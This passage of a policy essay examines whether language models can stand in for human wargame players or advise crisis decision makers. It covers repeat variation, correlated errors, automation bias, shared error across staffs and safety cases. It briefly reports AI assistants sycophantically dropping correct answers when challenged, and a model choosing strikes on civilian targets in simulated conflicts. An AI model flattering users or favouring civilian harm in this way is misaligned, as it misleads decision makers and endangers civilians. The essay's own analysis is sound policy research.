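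People can be unresponsive too. Most Blotto players barely changed their plans when models joined the tournament, although the best plan depends on the opponents. Making the same choice each time can also be sensible. In a betting task, people raised their bets as the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points throughout. Always betting the maximum of 95% would have given the highest expected score, so both models were close to the best strategy by that standard.

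The first criterion distinguishes repeated model runs from different people most clearly. The second distinguishes them less clearly, and the result for the third depends heavily on the model and the task.

### Simulating particular people

Much human variation is also hard to explain. When Park and colleagues asked participants the same survey questions two weeks later, only 79.5% of the answers were the same. The rest changed even though the participants had the same life histories and mostly the same beliefs, so we can't expect a simulation based on stable traits to predict every answer.

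This gives a reasonable benchmark for a model that imitates one person. An automated interviewer spent two hours asking each participant about their life and views. For the current version of the study, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each person and asked it to predict answers it had not seen.

| Information or method | Matching survey answers |
|---|---|
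| Always guessing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based only on demographics predicted people's answers almost no better than guessing the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency. The demographic simulations also produced answers that varied too little, and the added information removed 57% of that shortfall.

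This is strong evidence that model answers are narrow partly because the model lacks information about individuals. If a prompt describes a player only as a 50-year-old colonel, the model has little basis for making this colonel different from any other. An interview supplies the beliefs and experiences that make people disagree, and variation that follows from them more plausibly resembles human variation than variation produced by raising the temperature.

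But the improvement did not extend to economic games, which are closer to crisis decisions than survey questions are. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma and four other games for real money. Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.21 when people played again. The simulated players' choices also remained too close to those that would earn the most money.

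The interviews covered childhood, work, family and social issues, so an interview about war and risk might predict crisis decisions better. Researchers could test this by interviewing wargame players beforehand and simulating each player separately. Heads of government are less likely to sit for two hours of questions, though their speeches and memoirs might partly substitute.

### Can models replace human players?

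Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that researchers can learn about models, but very little about people, from games played entirely by models. They call it a category error to treat such games as wargames. In their view, a wargame exists to study human judgment, and players bring professional knowledge, cultural attitudes to risk and beliefs that they might never mention in an interview. How a team reaches its decision can matter as much as the decision. After the game, researchers can ask the players why they rejected a warning or gave in to a colleague.

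Panda and Reddie also doubt that training data represents how leaders think. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials often express doubts only in private. A model that learns from public statements may therefore learn a more aggressive nuclear strategy than leaders would follow. This is plausible, but some private deliberations are now public, including the transcripts of Kennedy's meetings. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that nobody knows how models weigh these sources.

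In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that models will ever play matrix wargames (games in which players argue for their proposed moves) as experts do. She concentrates on the oddities of human players. They arrive with grudges and favourite colleagues, they forget things, and even a well-informed expert draws on far less information than a model does. They also play with survival in mind, whereas a model produces the best answer it can to the task it is given.

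A leader who forgets part of a briefing or distrusts an ally may well make a different decision in a real crisis, so a simulation should include such possibilities. A player's grudge against the person running the game also makes the play more human, but it doesn't make the player decide more like a president. Researchers could give a simulated player an incomplete briefing or a history with a rival, but they would then need evidence that the model reacted to these details as people do.

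The category error argument is strongest when researchers want to discover something new about human decisions. A model might still predict ordinary choices well enough to help plan a game, and GPT-3.5 chose many actions at rates similar to those of human experts. But we know about this similarity only because 48 human teams played the same scenario. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with newer models, given how much cooperation changed between model generations in Affonso's data.

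Panda and Reddie would keep people as the decision makers and use models to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions, suggest how an adversary might respond and search debrief notes for patterns. None of these jobs requires a model to choose as a person would.

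## Which comparison matters when a model advises a decision maker?

A model that advises a decision maker doesn't have to choose as a person would, unlike one that simulates a player in a wargame. A president who asks a model about a blockade wants good advice, whether or not a human expert would have given it. Critics of model advice point out that another run might have produced a different answer. Defenders reply that people vary too. Kennedy's advisers split almost evenly over an air strike on Cuba, and their disagreement didn't lead people to conclude that presidents should do without advisers.

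### "People vary too"

The reply rests on four premises:

1. Human advisers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments.
2. Models vary no more than people do.
3. Governments are right to take advice from people despite this variation.
4. If a fault doesn't rule out a human adviser, the same fault shouldn't rule out a model.

If all four hold, inconsistency alone is no objection to a model's advice.

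There is strong evidence that people's judgments vary, but it is much less clear that models vary no more than people do. The models' repeat variation fell within the human range, but the people in those studies were judging fingerprints, tissue samples and lotteries rather than making crisis decisions. An average across models is also of little use to an office that has bought only one, because the premise could be true of a steady model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and false of an erratic one such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

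Governments rely on people who disagree and change their minds, but they also try to limit the harm this causes. Courts hear appeals, hospitals have a second pathologist review a slide, and presidents consult several advisers together. The third premise therefore supports, at most, using an inconsistent model with safeguards that work about as well as these.

The fourth premise is reasonable only if inconsistency does as much damage in a model as in a human adviser. A president can question an inconsistent adviser, hold him to account and ask somebody else, but all of this works differently with a model.

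### Who answers for the advice?

Suppose a staff officer wants the president to send warships, and the office's model recommends doing so in 20% of runs. If he runs the prompt five times, he has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one memo in favour. With ten runs, the chance rises to 89%. He can then pass on a favourable memo and delete the others.

A decision maker could also go from one human expert to another until he hears the advice he wants, but experts remember what they told him and may talk to one another. With a model, the obvious remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and record them all. A rule about how to use the model would therefore meet this form of the objection without a ban.

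Records don't determine who is responsible for bad advice. A human adviser whose prediction fails can lose influence or a job, and knows this beforehand. A model faces no such loss, so responsibility has to fall on the people who chose it, wrote the prompt and relied on the answer. They have less excuse than a president whose adviser gave unusually poor advice one day, because they could have spent an afternoon measuring how much the model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

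### Can the president question it?

When LeMay cited the Lebanon landing to show that the Soviets would back down, Kennedy could judge for himself whether that landing was a good guide to Berlin. The exchange was useful because it exposed LeMay's assumption, and it would have been useful even if he had changed his mind the next day.

A president can question a model too, but if she asks in a new conversation why it recommended the opposite yesterday, the new run can only produce new reasons. If she asks in the same conversation, her challenge may itself change the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them.

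Those assistants are now old, and human aides also give way to presidents. A staff can test a model for giving way by challenging its good answers as well as its bad ones. If the model changes both equally often, the president learns very little from questioning it.

### What is a second opinion worth?

A second opinion helps most when the two advisers make different mistakes. Suppose n advisers each rate how forceful a reply should be. Their errors have the same variance V, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

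V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If each adviser's error has variance V and any two advisers' errors have correlation r, the variance of the average of n advisers is the sum of n variances of V and n(n − 1) covariances of rV, divided by n². For five advisers with independent errors, this is 0.2V. If r is 0.8, it is 0.84V, so the five are equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisers. Adding more advisers of the same kind cannot bring the variance below 0.8V.

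Five runs of one model are less informative than five independent advisers, because averaging the runs reduces only the error that comes from random sampling. Mistakes caused by the training or the briefing remain, since every run shares them. If shared error accounts for 80% of the error variance, the correlation between the runs' errors, r, is 0.8. Five identical recommendations therefore show that the model is consistent on this prompt, but they provide almost no additional evidence that it is right.

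A model from another company should be a better second opinion, though perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The overlap might be higher or lower on crisis questions.

Human panels aren't independent either, since their members often read the same briefings and argue with one another. If r were 0.3 among five people, the variance of their average would be 0.44V. We don't have a good estimate of r for crisis advice from people or from models, so it would be unfair to assume 0 for people and 0.8 for models. But runs of a single model have far more in common than any five people do.

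### The best case for an inconsistent adviser

A noisy adviser can make a leader's decisions less noisy. Suppose a leader forms her own view of how forceful to be, then moves a fraction w of the way towards independent advice. If H is the variance of her own judgment and M is the variance of the advice, the variance of her decision is

(1 − w)²H + w²M

Suppose a decision maker gives the model's advice a weight (w) of 0.3, and the variances of her own judgment (H) and of the advice (M) are both 4, a typical error of two points on a scale from 0 to 10. The variance of her decision is 0.49 × 4 + 0.09 × 4 = 2.32. This is 42% lower than if she had relied on her own judgment alone, even though the advice varies as much as her judgment does.

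With w at 0.3, the advice makes the leader's decisions less variable as long as its variance is less than about 5.7 times that of her own judgment. This is a better argument than "people vary too" because it doesn't require models to be as consistent as people. It also suits models because staff can easily average several runs to remove much of the random scatter before the leader sees the advice.

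The calculation assumes that her errors and the model's are independent. If the same officials brief the president and write the prompt, their mistakes may affect both her judgment and the model's advice. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the variance is 3.16 instead of 2.32.

Averaging also passes on part of any bias in the advice. If the advice is 3 points too forceful on average, her decisions become 0.9 points too forceful on average. If she had no bias of her own, her mean squared error is then 2.32 + 0.81 = 3.13, still below the 4 she started with. The gain disappears once the advice's bias exceeds about 4.3 points. But squared error treats too much force and too little as equally bad, which few people would accept in a nuclear crisis.

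A leader also can't always average the model's advice with her own judgment, because some decisions, such as whether to invade, are yes-or-no. If she adopts the advice outright in 30% of cases and ignores it in the rest, the variance stays at 4 (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 4), and she loses the benefit of averaging. In *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that people often choose between two opinions when combining them would be more accurate. The argument for a noisy adviser is therefore strongest for estimates, such as the chance of a reprisal, and weakest for yes-or-no orders.

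### How far do people follow advice?

In the usual advice-taking experiment, people estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate and can then revise their own. They typically move between a fifth and a third of the way toward the other estimate, so 0.3 is a reasonable value for w. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that lay people gave more weight to an estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who worked on US national security gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

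Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is algorithm aversion. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

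The largest experiment in a military setting used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide. They then saw one recommendation, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

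Participants changed 23% of their answers. Half the recommendations were wrong, so about half would have contradicted the participant's first answer, however skilled the participant was. If nearly all the changes came after the adviser disagreed, participants changed their answer in close to 46% of those cases.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice the most. Their estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

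In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong and the visible features were enough to show the error, cadets followed the AI an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, don't overlap.

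Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain why the cadets were harder to mislead than the public. That is possible, but in their statistical model, neither a person's background in AI nor their performance in the practice rounds predicted whether they followed wrong advice, even though the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public only 52%. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI tools. We can't determine the cause from this study.

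The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would be a serious problem. This figure is probably too high, because the rounds counted seem to include those in which the AI confirmed a cadet's first answer. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected the advice.

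Of the participants in the two experiments, these cadets are the closest to security professionals, but they are still students. The task also has a correct answer that a careful person can check against a guide. A president can't check a recommendation to blockade an island that way, so she may find it harder to notice bad advice, or may trust her own judgment more.

### One answer or several?

Participants in both experiments saw one recommendation per aircraft. Nobody saw the AI call the same aircraft friendly and then hostile, so the results don't show how people treat an adviser they know is inconsistent.

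The cadets did respond to information about reliability. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. An officer who learned that three of five runs recommended warships might likewise rely on the model less than one who read a single confidently worded memo, and an experiment could easily test this.

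Ordinary chat tools show one answer at a time, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways report in *AI Decision Support Systems* that some military systems give commanders a ranked list of courses of action. A language model can still produce such a list in a single run, and the list then doesn't show whether another run would have ranked the options differently. A user who runs a model only once can't see this inconsistency. If the model recommends warships 20% of the time, a user who runs it three times has a 48% chance of getting inconsistent recommendations.

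### When many staffs use the same model

If ten staffs each have an adviser who is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the advisers' errors are independent, all ten staffs get bad advice at once about one time in ten billion. If they all use one model that is wrong equally often and gives everyone the same answer, they all get bad advice at once one time in ten. Either way, one staff in ten gets bad advice on average, so testing each staff separately would show no difference between the two arrangements.

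This is shared error, and its importance depends on how closely people follow the advice. Combining the two formulas gives the variance of the average decision of n staffs:

((1 − w)²H + w²M(1 + (n − 1)r))/n

Suppose H and M are both 4, and five staffs receive advice with a correlation of 0.8 because they use the same model. Without advice, the variance of their average decision is 0.8. It falls to 0.69 if each staff moves 30% of the way towards the advice, but rises to 1.72 if each moves 70% of the way. With a hundred staffs, moving even 30% of the way raises the variance from 0.04 to 0.31.

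A single shared model can therefore help a few staffs that use it cautiously and still harm the military as a whole. The harm would be hard to see from inside the military because the staffs would agree with one another more than before, and a noise audit would record that as an improvement.

When several staffs consult the same model, some randomness in its answers is an advantage, though a poor safeguard. If the model gives bad advice in 80% of runs, on average two of ten staffs will get good advice, whereas a perfectly consistent model whose one answer was bad would give it to all ten. Chance decides which staffs benefit, however. Different models or human advisers would be a better source of variety, because their advice would differ for reasons other than chance.

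*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports that LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulated conflict, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. An official who buys one of these models for every headquarters is therefore making a policy decision, perhaps without knowing it, about how much risk to civilians those headquarters will be advised to accept.

Advice from a model may also make people think more alike. Defense One (2026) cites an Air Force Research Laboratory paper that warns that language models can homogenise their users' reasoning. Experiments on other tasks have found similar effects. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which people thought up ideas, such as new toys, and found that the ideas of people who used ChatGPT were more similar. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize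 Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people in India and the United States wrote with or without AI suggestions, and the suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles.

Both studies concern ideas and writing, so their results may not apply directly to crisis decisions. A person who accepts a model's idea for a toy may still resist its advice to mobilise an army.

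The direct test would be a wargame in which only some teams have a model. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, calls for experimental games of this kind that are simple enough to repeat dozens or hundreds of times. His main concern is whether AI advice makes leaders more aggressive, but the same games could show whether it makes their decisions more alike. Researchers would compare pairwise disagreement among teams with and without the model. They should also give some teams one run of the model and others several, and check whether teams that agree have chosen the model's usual answer.

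### Matching the benchmark to the use

The right human comparison depends on the model's job.

| Use | Human benchmark | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, consulted once | The same person asked again, with no memory of the first answer | Repeat variation |
| One model serving many staffs | Many advisers with partly separate errors | Shared error |
| A model replacing a panel | A panel of people with different views | Range of views |
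| Simulated players in a wargame | Human players of the same game | The full distribution of human choices |

The argument that people vary too is strongest when a leader consults one adviser once, because a person's answer, like a model's, might have been different on another day. Repetition can also reduce the problem. If a model recommends warships in 20% of runs, the majority of five runs will recommend them only 6% of the time. Two offices that each follow a majority would disagree in 11% of cases, compared with 32% if each relied on a single run. But if sending warships is the right decision, following the majority reduces the chance of getting the right advice from 20% to 6%.

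When many staffs use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. Measuring how much a person's decisions vary from day to day doesn't show how likely that is. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would pass the consistency test for a single adviser, but it could be the most dangerous choice when many staffs rely on it.

A panel's job is often to raise options that the leader would otherwise miss. If one run in ten suggests a negotiated trade, there is a 41% chance that the idea appears at least once in five runs and an 88% chance that it appears in twenty. More runs don't help if the model never suggests it. A fair test would be to collect the options that a human panel raises on a set of cases and count how many the model also finds, along with any good ones that the panel missed. Because the leader needs to hear an idea only once, the model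 doesn't need to suggest each option as often as people do.

Proportions do matter when models stand in for human players. Payne points out that models can play thousands of games, producing data that would take decades to gather from history or cost too much to collect from people. More games give a more precise estimate of the model's rate but don't bring that rate closer to the human one. If 9% of human cabinets would use nuclear weapons and a model does so in 20% of runs, its rate will still be 11 percentage points too high after a thousand games.

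### What governments have promised

Official commitments deal much more with who decides to use nuclear weapons than with who advises. Jensen and colleagues list seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on their list. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle of human control in November 2024.

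In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States went further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers advice but doesn't limit the model's influence. An officer who reads a model's recommendation and passes it to the president is arguably a human in the loop.

Other official texts address automation bias directly. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that a draft text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 also called on states to detect and correct automation bias. Neither provision specifies how often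 a model may contradict itself or whether users should see more than one run.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, leaves a bigger gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it doesn't cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute the gap to a mistaken belief that such systems pose little risk because a human still decides.

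Supporters of model advice often accept the rule about human control. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions, but wants the American military to use language models to understand how crises escalate. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk. If so, a promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision does not address most of AI's influence.

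On a Lawfare podcast, one speaker described the case for letting AI quickly give a president a list of options, then countered it with Cold War near misses. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. Petrov's doubts were valuable because they didn't come from the system that had raised the false alarm. His example is a good reason to have someone assess the situation before reading the model's answer, though it doesn't show that a model should never suggest options.

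### A safety case for advice

In 2026, Matlin and Riedl demanded an auditable safety case. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If it is auditable, outsiders can check the evidence and find weak steps in the argument. Engineers already write safety cases for other dangerous systems, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI models used in defence should also meet established assurance standards.

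Current testing falls well short of a safety case. The leading AI companies set most of their own safety standards, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover military decision support. With a safety case, whoever wants to use the model would bear the burden of proof. They would also have to state the use, which determines whether they need evidence about repeat variation, shared error, range of views or resemblance to human players.

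Some of that evidence is easier to get for a model than for a person. To show with 95% confidence that a model recommends nuclear use in fewer than one in a thousand runs of a given prompt, a tester needs about 3,000 runs with no such recommendation. No one could run that test on a national security adviser. An auditor could also repeat the model's runs, try other wordings and languages, and inspect the records.

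The result would cover only the prompts and model version that the auditor tested, and a model update could invalidate it. A long series of English runs would miss a failure like Claude Sonnet 4.6's change of advice between English and Japanese. Real crises also tend to differ from the ones testers prepared for.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* why AI systems are harder to inspect than nuclear missiles. Nuclear inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement reveals a harmful tendency in an AI system before it causes damage, and methods for reading a model's internal workings aren't yet good enough to convince all experts. An auditor therefore has to rely mostly on how an AI adviser behaves in tests.

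There is also no agreed threshold for "acceptably safe" advice. Engineers can specify the load a bridge must carry, but experts still disagree about whether a blockade was safer than an air strike in 1962, even though they have the tapes and know the outcome. A safety case can show that a model is steady, that its advice doesn't change with the language, and that users see when runs give different advice, but it can't show that the advice is wise.

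There are good reasons to hold a model to a stricter standard than a general, for whom nobody writes a safety case. Generals go through decades of assessment, and the US military screens and monitors personnel who work with nuclear weapons. Unlike a flawed general, a flawed model can also advise every headquarters at once. The standard should still depend on the use. A model that adds options to a list before a human staff debates it needs a much less demanding safety case than one whose single answer goes straight to the president.
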